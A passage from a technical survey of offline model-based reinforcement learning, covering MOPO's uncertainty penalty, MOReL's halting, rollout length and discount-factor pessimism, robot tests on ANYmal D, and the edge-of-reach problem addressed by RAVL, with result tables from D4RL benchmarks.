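On HalfCheetah's ordinary data, the penalty did not change the average return, but it made returns vary far less between runs. It mattered most on the two new tasks, where MOPO beat the best recorded episode. The unpenalized average of −981 for jumping is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across runs, and MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on the same task. The result on Ant is clearer because both unpenalized methods earned almost nothing.

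Using the true error improved performance by 9% on one task and not at all on the other, so a better uncertainty estimate would have helped little on these two tasks. MOPO could move only so far from its data, however. It could turn Ant by 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

### Halting at uncertain steps

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in the same month as MOPO, proposed an all-or-nothing version of the same idea. It classifies every state-action pair as "known" or "unknown". Known pairs keep their predicted reward and next state, while an unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a fixed negative reward at every step. A plan that reaches an unknown pair therefore receives none of the reward the model predicts beyond that point.

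In theory, a combination is known if the total variation distance between model and environment is guaranteed to be below a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues then show that a policy's return with halting cannot exceed its real return by more than a small amount that depends on the threshold. They also bound what the caution costs. Leaving aside errors below the threshold, with rewards between −1 and 1 the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

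2/(1 − γ) × expected value of γᵀ

where T is the step at which the best policy first needs an unknown action. With γ = 0.99, possible returns run from −100 to 100. If the best policy needs an unknown action at step 10, the bound on the loss is 181. If it first needs one at step 200, the bound is 27. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from a fixed dataset can do much better.

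In practice, they train four networks and measure the largest difference between any two of their predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, the rollout ends with a large negative reward. On Hopper, they varied the threshold, expressed as a multiple of the largest such difference in the dataset. For this test they dropped the negative reward, so the only penalty for entering an unknown region was that the rollout ended.

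| Threshold | Return in the model with halting | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without halting, the model overestimated the return by about 850. With the strictest threshold, it underestimated the return by almost as much, and the policy was the worst of all. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to the many abrupt endings, which make it hard for the learning algorithm to find a good policy even inside the model. The best threshold was the largest disagreement in the data, which treats everything the agent has seen as known.

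Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has an advantage over halting because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to states the data cover well. Suppose Hopper's usual gait earns 0.8 per step, for a return of 80 over 100 steps. A faster gait that the data also cover well earns 1 per step, but switching to it takes three poorly covered steps with u = 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the reward for each of those steps from 0.8 to 0.3. The plan's penalized return is still about 98, so Hopper switches. If Hopper had to halt at the first uncertain step, it would never count the faster gait's rewards and would keep its usual gait.

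The advantage exists only because λ is small. At the theoretical value of 99, the three steps would lower the plan's return to about −48, so the soft penalty would rule out the plan too. A small λ also puts Hopper at risk of falling, since the model may be wrong about those three steps.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats MOPO and MOReL as closely related methods that differ mainly in this choice between a penalty and a cut-off. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a cut-off, ending rollouts as MOReL does but without the extra negative reward.

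MOReL's published D4RL average is higher than MOPO's (64.4 against 36.6), but the difference can't be credited to halting alone. MOReL's scores come from a later release of the datasets, on which performance is better, and the two methods use different uncertainty measures and learning algorithms. They also predict over very different lengths. MOReL trains its policy on rollouts of up to 400 or 500 steps, the full length of its shortened tasks, while MOPO uses one or five. MOReL was therefore already relying on halting in 2020 to make very long predictions usable.

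### Longer rollouts with a larger penalty

Whether MOPO's rollouts could usefully be longer depends on where in a rollout the model's errors occur. If predictions got steadily worse with every step, the penalty would soon outweigh the rewards, and longer rollouts would add little. To test whether this happens in Hopper and HalfCheetah, Lu and colleagues took rollouts from policies that exploited the model, loaded each predicted state and action into the simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

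The errors came in occasional spikes rather than growing steadily. Most steps were fairly accurate, and the model often went back to making good predictions after a spike. Long rollouts contained more spikes mainly because they had more steps.

This test measures the error of each step separately, the same quantity that appears in the telescoping lemma. After a spike in error, the simulated Hopper may be in a state that the real one would never have reached with the same actions. But if that state is possible for Hopper and the model predicts correctly from there, the later steps are still valid training data. A five-step limit discards them, while a penalty can reduce the reward at the spike and keep the rest. This works only if u rises at the spikes, and Lu and colleagues found that the better uncertainty measures detect most of them.

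Longer rollouts also train the agent on more relevant states. Hopper is still close to the state recorded under the old policy after five steps, but by 40 steps its current policy has brought it to the kinds of states it will face when deployed.

Lu and colleagues then tuned the rollout length together with the penalty. They used Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. It could choose among six uncertainty measures, rollouts of 1 to 50 steps, up to 15 networks and a wide range of weights. The results for each dataset were:

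| Dataset | Rollout length | λ | Tuned score | MOPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 12 | 6.64 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 37 | 0.96 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 6 | 5.92 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 5 | 4.56 | 104.2 | 67.6 |
| Hopper random | 47 | 4.46 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 5 | 5.90 | 90.8 | 66.7 |
| Hopper medium | 42 | 37.28 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
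| Hopper medium-expert | 43 | 39.08 | 105.8 | 24.9 |
| Walker2d random | 12 | 0.21 | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 47 | 2.48 | 65.8 | 37.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 14 | 5.28 | 79.7 | −0.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 37 | 0.99 | 97.1 | 46.2 |
| Average | | | 65.2 | 34.2 |

The chosen rollouts ranged from 5 to 47 steps, and on half the datasets they were at least 37 steps. The average score nearly doubled, to about the level that MOReL had reported on the better data. Two of the largest gains came on Hopper's medium and medium-expert data, where the chosen rollouts were longer than 40 steps and the chosen penalty weights were far above the 1 or 5 that Yu and colleagues had tried.

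It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the longer rollouts, because the search changed four settings at once and two of the big gains came with rollouts of only five steps. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the search chose seven networks, MOPO's own uncertainty measure, five steps and a penalty weight of 4.56. Yu and colleagues list almost the same settings for that dataset, with a weight of 5, so the gap between 67.6 and 104.2 may partly be variation between runs. Long rollouts also did not always go with large weights. Three of the six longest had a weight below 3, although weights for different uncertainty measures are not directly comparable.

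The search could also test each setting in the simulator, which a real offline agent cannot do. In a second experiment, closer to real use, Lu and colleagues fixed the rollout length at 20 steps on every dataset, used the standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction as u, and let an automatic rule adjust λ during training toward a fixed target. This single setup averaged 49.0, 43% higher than MOPO, even though MOPO's settings had been tuned separately for each dataset. Lu and colleagues had based their choices on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so Walker2d tested the setup on a robot they had not studied. Adding a second setup with 10-step rollouts, and taking the better of the two on each dataset, raised the average to 57.8.

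MOPO's rollouts can therefore be several times longer than the original five steps without hurting performance, if the penalty changes with the length. Lu and colleagues still got their best results by adjusting the length for each dataset.

### A hundred predicted steps on real robots

Unlike real robots, these simulators are nearly noise-free and let the agent observe the complete state. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained policies on 100-step rollouts with an uncertainty penalty and ran them on physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They describe this as the first full-scale use of uncertainty-penalized offline learning on a physical robot.

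The RWM-U model takes the last 32 observations as input, a little over half a second of movement. During training it predicts eight steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, so it learns to handle the imperfect inputs it will receive in a rollout. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of past inputs, feeds five separate output networks. Each predicts the next observation, and u is the variance among their predictions. These networks are less independent than those in MOPO's ensemble because they share the same memory. Even so, u rose along with the actual error on a test rollout with ANYmal D.

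The policy learns through MOPO-PPO, which subtracts λu from each predicted reward, as MOPO does, but replaces soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO improves a policy in small steps, using only rollouts from its latest version. Robotics researchers favour PPO for walking because it is more stable. In each round of training, 4,096 simulated copies of the robot start from recorded observations and move for 100 steps inside the model, or two seconds of real time. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 rewards carry 63% of the total weight of all future rewards.

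In simulation, MOPO-PPO did better than the same method without a penalty, especially at walking, where the unpenalized policies collided with things or fell. The difference was smaller when a robot arm had to reach a target.

For the hardware tests, Li and colleagues trained the model on different mixtures of simulated and real recordings and scored the resulting policies on the real ANYmal D:

| Training data or method | Score |
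|---|---|
| 1 million simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Model-free policy trained online in a simulator | 0.88 |

The best mixture beat the policy that had collected its data and slightly outperformed a conventional policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator. It included about an hour of real walking data. Adding more real data made the results worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. The real robot had been kept safe while recording, so its data contained few falls or near-falls from which the model could learn what to avoid.

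The penalty worked well only with a moderate weight, λ. With λ = 0.2, the robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With λ = 1, they walked well, and with λ = 2, they stood still or made only small, ineffective movements. Li and colleagues kept the rollout length at 100 steps in this comparison, so it does not show whether the weight would have needed less careful tuning with shorter rollouts. Predicted reward cannot be used to choose the weight, because the policies that failed with λ = 0.2 had earned high rewards inside the model.

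## When a shorter horizon is itself a form of pessimism

Lowering the discount factor, like adding an uncertainty penalty, is a way of planning for the worst case. Hu, Yang and colleagues prove in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a lower discount factor gives the same policy as assuming that every step carries a small fixed chance of something going as badly as possible.

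### Planning for the worst plausible model

A model fitted to limited data is only one of many that could explain the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an approach that gathers all plausible transition rules into an "uncertainty set". The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst model in the set.

Hu and colleagues use a simple set of models. Each follows the learned model with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, sends the agent to a state drawn from an arbitrary distribution. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "R-contamination" and recommends it for systems that suffer random disturbances or deliberate attacks.

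The worst model in the set always sends the agent to the state with the lowest value. The worst-case value W therefore satisfies

W(s) = max over actions of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) × average W(s′) + γε × W_min ]

where the average is over the next states that the learned model predicts, and W_min is the lowest value of any state. The last term is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a fixed bonus that the agent receives at every step whatever it does. Removing it lowers every value by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest of the equation describes ordinary planning in the learned model with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε).

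With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the new discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The planning horizon falls from 100 steps to 1/(1 − 0.9405), or about 17.

If the worst state has a value of zero, the constant disappears and the values match as well as the policies. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) gets this result by assuming a "fail state" with no further reward. For Hopper, this is the state after a fall. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9405 is the same as planning with 0.99 and assuming a 5% chance of falling at every step, regardless of how Hopper moves.

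This kind of pessimism can make Hopper take more risks. In the earlier example, a lunge earns an extra 2 now but causes a fall at step 40. The agent assumes an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) that it will have fallen by then anyway, so it values the loss at only about 1.4, compared with 67 at the original discount factor. The agent lunges because this loss is smaller than the immediate gain of 2.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) contains another proof of the equivalence. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the jump can follow any distribution over states without changing the policy, as long as the distribution is the same for every state and action. An agent that expected a 5% chance of landing in the best possible state would therefore choose the same policy, because only the constant would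 change. The policy depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future and contains no information about where the model is likely to be wrong.

### The same uncertainty in every state

If the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set, a policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its real return. But one badly predicted transition can require a large ε for the whole task. In an earlier example, the model gave a lunge a 90% chance of a clean landing when the real chance was 50%. The set includes the real environment only if (1 − ε) × 90% is at most 50%, so ε must be at least 0.44. The discount factor then drops to 0.55, and the agent looks about two steps ahead even where its model is perfect.

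The alternative is to let ε depend on the state and action. Rearranging the equation gives

W(s) = max over actions of [ r(s, a) − γε(s, a) × (average W(s′) − W_min) + γ × average W(s′) ]

The agent uses the full discount factor again and subtracts an uncertainty penalty, λu, from the reward. The uncertainty u is ε(s, a), and the weight λ is γ times the amount the agent would lose by landing in the worst state. MOPO's guarantee uses the largest possible weight, γ/(1 − γ), so it penalizes every uncertain step as if the agent could lose the maximum amount.

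*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) proves a similar result for sets of all models within some distance of the learned one, where the allowed distance can vary by state and action. Planning for the worst case in such a set is equivalent to ordinary planning with a reward penalty proportional to the allowed distance and to how much values vary between states.

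Suppose Hopper can take a familiar step or an untested one, and the model predicts that either will lead to a state worth 80 more than a fall. If ε is 0.001 for the familiar step and 0.2 for the untested one, the penalties are 0.08 and 15.8. A lower discount factor applies the same ε to both steps. If that ε is 0.05, each penalty is about 4, so the penalties don't favor the familiar step.

A lower discount factor still differs from a MOPO penalty with equal uncertainty everywhere. That penalty would subtract the same amount from every reward, which would not change the best policy in a task that never ends. A lower discount factor can change it, because its implicit penalty is larger where the agent expects more future reward.

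The equivalence also requires that the jump can reach any state from any other in a single step. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a more realistic uncertainty set, in which the jump can only reach neighbouring states. The worst state within reach is less bad for a robot that is standing securely than for one that is already tipping over. The worst-case term therefore differs between states, and the agent can no longer ignore it as a constant.

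A designer would normally want more caution where there is less data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a separate penalty for each state-action pair and makes it small where the data are plentiful. A lower discount factor has no such adjustment. Rathnam and colleagues show this by treating it as a prior, a set of imaginary observations that the agent adds to its real data before fitting the model. The number of imaginary observations for each state-action pair is

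real observations × (γ − γₚ)/γₚ

where γₚ is the lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.9405, this adds one imaginary observation for every 19 real ones. A pair that the agent has seen 19 times gets one, and a pair it has seen 1,900 times gets 100, so the prior has a weight of 5% in both cases. With an ordinary prior of one imaginary observation per pair, the weight would fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

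Rathnam and colleagues used three small problems, including Jiang and colleagues' random 10-state problems, to compare a lower discount factor with a prior. When every state-action pair had the same amount of data, a lower discount factor and a matching prior gave identical losses, as the theorem predicts. When they instead chose states and actions at random, which made the amounts slightly uneven, a prior of fixed size did clearly better than a lower discount factor on two of the problems and about equally well on the third.

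They also calculated a separate ε for each state-action pair, with a formula that reduces it as data accumulate. Without any tuning, this beat a lower discount factor. On a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, it came close to the best result either single-setting method could reach, while a badly chosen single setting did much worse. These experiments support varying the correction by state and action, but they don't test pessimism directly, since the correction can raise a value as well as lower it. A version that corrected the value estimates instead of the model performed poorly.

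One could also vary the discount factor itself, as *AdaGamma* (2026) does with state-dependent discounting. This would not reproduce the method that Rathnam and colleagues tested, because when ε differs between actions, the term that the proof removes is no longer constant, and removing it can change the policy.

### Step limits and terminal values

The equivalence applies only to lowering the discount factor, not to stopping the plan after a fixed number of steps. Stopping after H steps amounts to assuming that the first H steps are completely safe and that everything ends after them, and no fixed ε describes both.

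Lowering the discount factor is, however, like setting a step limit of random length. Rathnam and colleagues show that a return with a lower discount factor is a weighted average of returns that stop after one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and count later rewards as zero. When the discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.9405, the one-step return gets a weight of 5%, the two-step return gets 4.75%, and the average length is 20 steps. A reward 10 steps away keeps 60% of the weight it had at 0.99, and one 40 steps away keeps 13%. A fixed limit of 20 steps would keep all of the first reward's weight and none of the second's.

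Shortening the horizon is less like pessimism when short rollouts end with a learned terminal value. If the agent adds an accurate terminal value to each shortened return, their average is the full return at the original discount factor. Distant rewards keep their normal weight, so no pessimism remains. The same is true of Dreamer and MBPO if their value functions are accurate.

### Two effects in offline learning

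Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways a lower discount factor can help an offline agent. When the dataset is small or covers the task poorly, they recommend using it to add regularization to a method that is already pessimistic. When the dataset is large and covers the task well, they recommend using it as the only source of pessimism.

For the first use, they derive a bound on the loss of pessimistic value iteration. Like Jiang and colleagues' bound, it adds a term for short-sightedness to a term for estimation error. The estimation term is larger when there is little data or when the data rarely include what the best policy would do, and in those cases a lower discount factor is better.

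In the guarantee proved for the second use, ε shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so the discount factor rises toward its evaluation value as data accumulates. With too little data, ε would exceed 1 and the guarantee would be meaningless. The proof is for a slightly different algorithm, in which ε can vary by state and action as long as its average over the data stays below a limit, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to a single lower discount factor.

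They first tested both effects on random problems with 900 states and 10 actions, leaving at least half of the state-action pairs out of the data. A lower discount factor made value estimates more accurate, both for a method that avoids actions missing from the data and for ordinary Q-learning, which does not. The benefit was larger when the method was worse at identifying missing actions or when the data covered fewer pairs. However, the test measured errors in the estimated values, and a more accurate estimate does not always give a better policy.

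For a more realistic test of regularization, they built small D4RL datasets from 50 medium-quality trajectories and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. They ran three offline methods with the usual discount factor of 0.99 and a lower one, mostly 0.95. BCQ restricts the policy to actions like those in the data, TD3+BC rewards it for imitating them, and COMBO also trains on a learned model's predictions. The scores were:

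| Robot and number of random fragments | BCQ | BCQ, lower γ | TD3+BC | TD3+BC, lower γ | COMBO | COMBO, lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 18.6 | 52.1 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
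| HalfCheetah, 100 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the random fragments ruined the scores of BCQ and TD3+BC at the usual discount factor but did little harm at the lower one. Without the fragments, the lower discount factor usually reduced their scores. The lower discount factor helped COMBO on these two robots even without added noise, which Hu and colleagues attribute to errors in the model's predictions. On HalfCheetah it made little difference. With more medium-quality data, the best discount factor for TD3+BC rose, as it had in Jiang and colleagues' small problems.

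The experiments that tested a lower discount factor as the main source of pessimism used SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic that trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. They covered HalfCheetah and Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The lower discount factor was 0.95, except on the door task, where it was 0.9.

| Dataset | Value networks | Score at 0.99 | Score at lower γ |
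|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 2 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 2 | 48.7 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 2 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 2 | 26.7 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Adroit pen | 50 | 3.6 | 97.1 |
| Adroit door | 50 | 2.2 | 106.4 |
| Adroit hammer | 50 | 65.5 | 100.6 |
| Adroit relocate | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gains on Adroit are the largest, but taking the lowest of 50 estimates is already strongly pessimistic. The HalfCheetah results are better evidence for the discount factor alone, because they used two value networks, as ordinary soft actor-critic does. On Hopper, even with 50 networks and the lower discount factor, SAC-N scored no more than about 23 on any dataset. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the best offline methods do better, and attribute this to the "coarse" effect of using one discount factor for every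 state and action.

The results are less consistent when rewards are rare. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 improved the score on the largest maze from 37.8 to 45.7, but made little difference on the smallest. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead reports that raising the discount factor to 0.999 was vital for good performance on these tasks. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99.

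The two experiments used different algorithms, and Hu and colleagues also changed the size of the goal reward on the larger mazes. The method that worked best at a discount factor of 0.999 already penalizes actions that differ from those in the data. That penalty may be why it could use such a high discount factor, since Hu and colleagues found with TD3+BC that the best discount factor generally rises as other safeguards get stronger.

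## How short rollouts can inflate value estimates

Short rollouts limit how much model error can build up, but they accumulate more error from bootstrapping because the agent depends more on the learned value at the end of each rollout. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) calls this a dilemma. In offline learning, bootstrapping errors can ruin a policy even if the model is exact. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) traces this failure to "edge-of-reach" states, which a rollout can reach only on its last step.

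### States that training never corrects

Suppose four states lie in a row, and each action moves the agent one state to the right:

A → B → C → D

The dataset contains A and B, and each rollout lasts two steps. The rollouts produce these training examples:

| Start of rollout | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | A → B | B → C |
| B | B → C | C → D |

Each example moves the value estimate for the state on the left of the arrow toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state on the right. C is the last state of one rollout, but the other rollout passes through it, so its estimate gets corrected too. D appears only on the right, so its estimate helps set the target for C, but no example tests that estimate against what happens after D. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because no policy can reach D with a step left in the rollout.

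Suppose D is really worth 50 and the value network happens to put it at 80. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the error passes back almost undiminished:

| State | True value | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| C | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| B | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| A | 51.5 | 80.6 |

Sims and colleagues show that an error of ε at the end of a k-step rollout adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the error at step t. With γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout therefore passes about 95% of the error back to its starting state.

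The network is as likely to underestimate D's value as to overestimate it, but the errors don't cancel out, for the same reason they don't in model exploitation. If C led to ten different edge-of-reach states, the agent would tend to head for one whose value the network overestimated.

A fixed error at D would inflate the other estimates by a fixed amount. In practice the estimates can keep growing, because a neural network that raises its estimate for C usually raises its estimates for similar states too. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes how values that training never updates directly can drift in this way. If raising C's estimate by 10 also raises D's by 10.5, C's next target rises by 0.99 × 10.5, or about 10.4, so each round adds more than the one before.

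A lower discount factor can break this loop. At 0.9, C's target would go up by only about 9.5, so the increases would shrink and the estimates would settle. The same paper recommends lowering the discount factor when value estimates are too high. Two ways of shortening the horizon therefore have opposite effects here: shorter rollouts create edge-of-reach states, while a lower discount factor limits the damage they do. (An agent that ignores all rewards after the cut avoids the problem entirely, since it uses no value estimate there.)

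An online agent that overestimates the value of state D can visit it and discover the error. D then enters the agent's replay buffer and becomes a starting point for new rollouts, which helps explain why MBPO can use short rollouts when it learns online. An offline agent can only start rollouts from a fixed set of states.

Model-free offline methods have a similar problem with actions. Their data usually cover whole episodes, so training updates value estimates for the recorded states, but the targets may depend on actions that nobody tried in those states. A model lets the agent try any action, which seems to solve this problem, but Sims and colleagues point out that short rollouts bring it back with untested states instead of untested actions.

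In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) had already suggested that updating the values of real states toward those of simulated states can mislead a policy. They proposed running the model backwards from real states, so that simulated values never serve as targets for real ones. They were concerned with inaccurate models, whereas an edge-of-reach state can be a real state that the model predicts correctly.

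### A small task with an exact model

To confirm this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a task simple enough that they knew the true values. The agent moves a point around a plane by up to one unit per step and earns more reward the closer the point is to a fixed goal. The point starts in a square that extends two units from the centre in each direction. The full task lasts 30 steps, but the agent trains on 10-step rollouts. Along either axis, the point can get at most 11 units from the centre in nine steps and 12 in ten, so positions between 11 and 12 are edge-of-reach.

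The rollouts used the task's real transition rule, so there was no model error, but the agent still failed. Its performance improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training), then declined as it began to aim for places it had not visited, whose values it had overestimated. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its value estimates grew without limit. The final policy took the agent to an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the reward.

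They then repeated the experiment with one change. Whenever a training target used the value of an edge-of-reach state, they replaced the estimate with the true value. This affected only 0.4% of states during training, and the agent learned the task. The model and the rollout length were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that errors in those value estimates caused the earlier failure.

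### Replacing the learned model with the real simulator

The same failure occurs on D4RL. Sims and colleagues ran the standard short rollouts from recorded states, but replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. They compared the results with the published scores of MOBILE, a strong method whose penalty measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the value of what comes next.

With the exact model, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on Hopper's medium-expert data and from 87.7 to 7.2 on Walker2d's medium data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it barely changed, going from 74.6 to 72.2. The average across nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. An earlier version of the paper included data from untrained policies, where the exact model lowered the Hopper score from 31.7 to 9.5. That version used MOPO's scores for comparison instead of MOBILE's, so the result does not depend on MOBILE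 being an especially strong method.

The penalties could not prevent the collapse because they all fell to zero. MOPO's penalty depends on the model's predicted spread, which is zero for an exact model of a deterministic simulator. MOReL's and MOBILE's penalties depend on disagreement between networks, which is also zero when every network predicts exactly. Raising λ has no effect because it only multiplies a penalty of zero. Without the penalties, the methods reduce to MBPO's short-rollout procedure.

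This does not contradict MOPO's guarantee of the best possible policy when the model is perfect and u is zero. The guarantee assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest return over rollouts of unlimited length. In practice, MOPO's rollouts last one or five steps, and a learned value replaces the return from later steps. The theory does not account for errors in that value.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all methods with penalties based on model uncertainty would fail in this test. That conclusion is too broad to cover Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL, which trains on rollouts of up to 500 steps. With an exact model, MOReL would train on whole episodes of its shortened tasks in the real simulator, much like an ordinary online learner. It also assigns a fixed low value to the HALT state, so it needs no learned value when it stops a rollout because of uncertainty. MOPO's penalty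 would not always disappear with an exact model, because even an exact model would predict some spread in an environment with real randomness.

An exact model is an extreme case, and a designer who had one could run full-length rollouts, so Sims and colleagues also tested models of intermediate accuracy on Walker2d's medium-expert data. They made these models by blending the learned model's predictions with the simulator's. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200. A designer who improves the model but keeps the short rollouts could therefore end up with a worse policy.

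### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which is pessimistic about values and has no penalty for model uncertainty. It trains several networks to estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Each network's training target uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

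target = r + γ × min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. In states that training updates often, the networks tend to agree, so taking the minimum changes little. Three networks might put such a state at 49, 50 and 51, and RAVL would use 49. At an edge-of-reach state, no data pull the estimates together. If they are 20, 50 and 80, RAVL uses 20, and the state no longer looks attractive.

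Ordinary soft actor-critic already takes the lower of two estimates, but this was not enough to prevent the collapse. RAVL uses 10 networks on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, where it uses 30. Its training also includes a term that keeps the networks from becoming too similar. In the small task, the estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL performed as well as the agent given the true values.

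On D4RL, RAVL did about as well with the exact model as with a learned one:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
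| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

The comparison slightly favours RAVL because, for the exact model, Sims and colleagues retuned the term that keeps RAVL's networks different from one another. Tuning λ could not have helped the penalty methods, but a different rollout length might have.

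Rollout length may also explain why HalfCheetah was mostly unaffected. On these datasets, RAVL uses five-step rollouts for HalfCheetah and one-step rollouts for Hopper and Walker2d. In a one-step rollout, the first predicted state is also the last, so every state outside the dataset is edge-of-reach. If the penalty methods used the same lengths, Hopper and Walker2d would have had far more uncorrected states than HalfCheetah.

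With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0 across all 12 datasets, including those from untrained policies. EDAC, a model-free method that also takes the lowest of several estimates, averages 76.0. The model therefore adds little on average, but it clearly helps on HalfCheetah's medium data, where RAVL scores 78.7 and EDAC 65.9. One likely reason is that EDAC gives low values to any action that differs much from the recorded ones. RAVL can try new actions in its model and learn their consequences, so it needs to be pessimistic only about states where it never acts.

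### Whether the penalties were really correcting model error

Sims and colleagues make the stronger claim that, on D4RL, the uncertainty penalties in earlier methods had mostly been correcting the edge-of-reach problem by accident, and that model error was a lesser concern.

Their best evidence comes from runs with a learned model and no penalty. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the value estimates rose above 10 billion. If the model had caused this by predicting rewards that were too high, those rewards would have had to be around 100 million per step. The actual predictions were close to the true rewards:

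| Dataset | Average reward in the model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Wrong predictions about the next state could not explain such values either, because with rewards below 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, no sequence of states can have a return above 1,000. The explosion must have come from the way the agent learned its values. It's harder to show that edge-of-reach states were responsible on D4RL, because the correction that worked in the small task requires the true values, which are unknown there.

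To explain how a penalty for model error could have helped, Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the variation among RAVL's value estimates. Both tend to be larger far from the data, so the penalty may discourage the agent from heading for edge-of-reach states. The correlation between the two was 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Even on Hopper, the two measures share only about a quarter of their variation.

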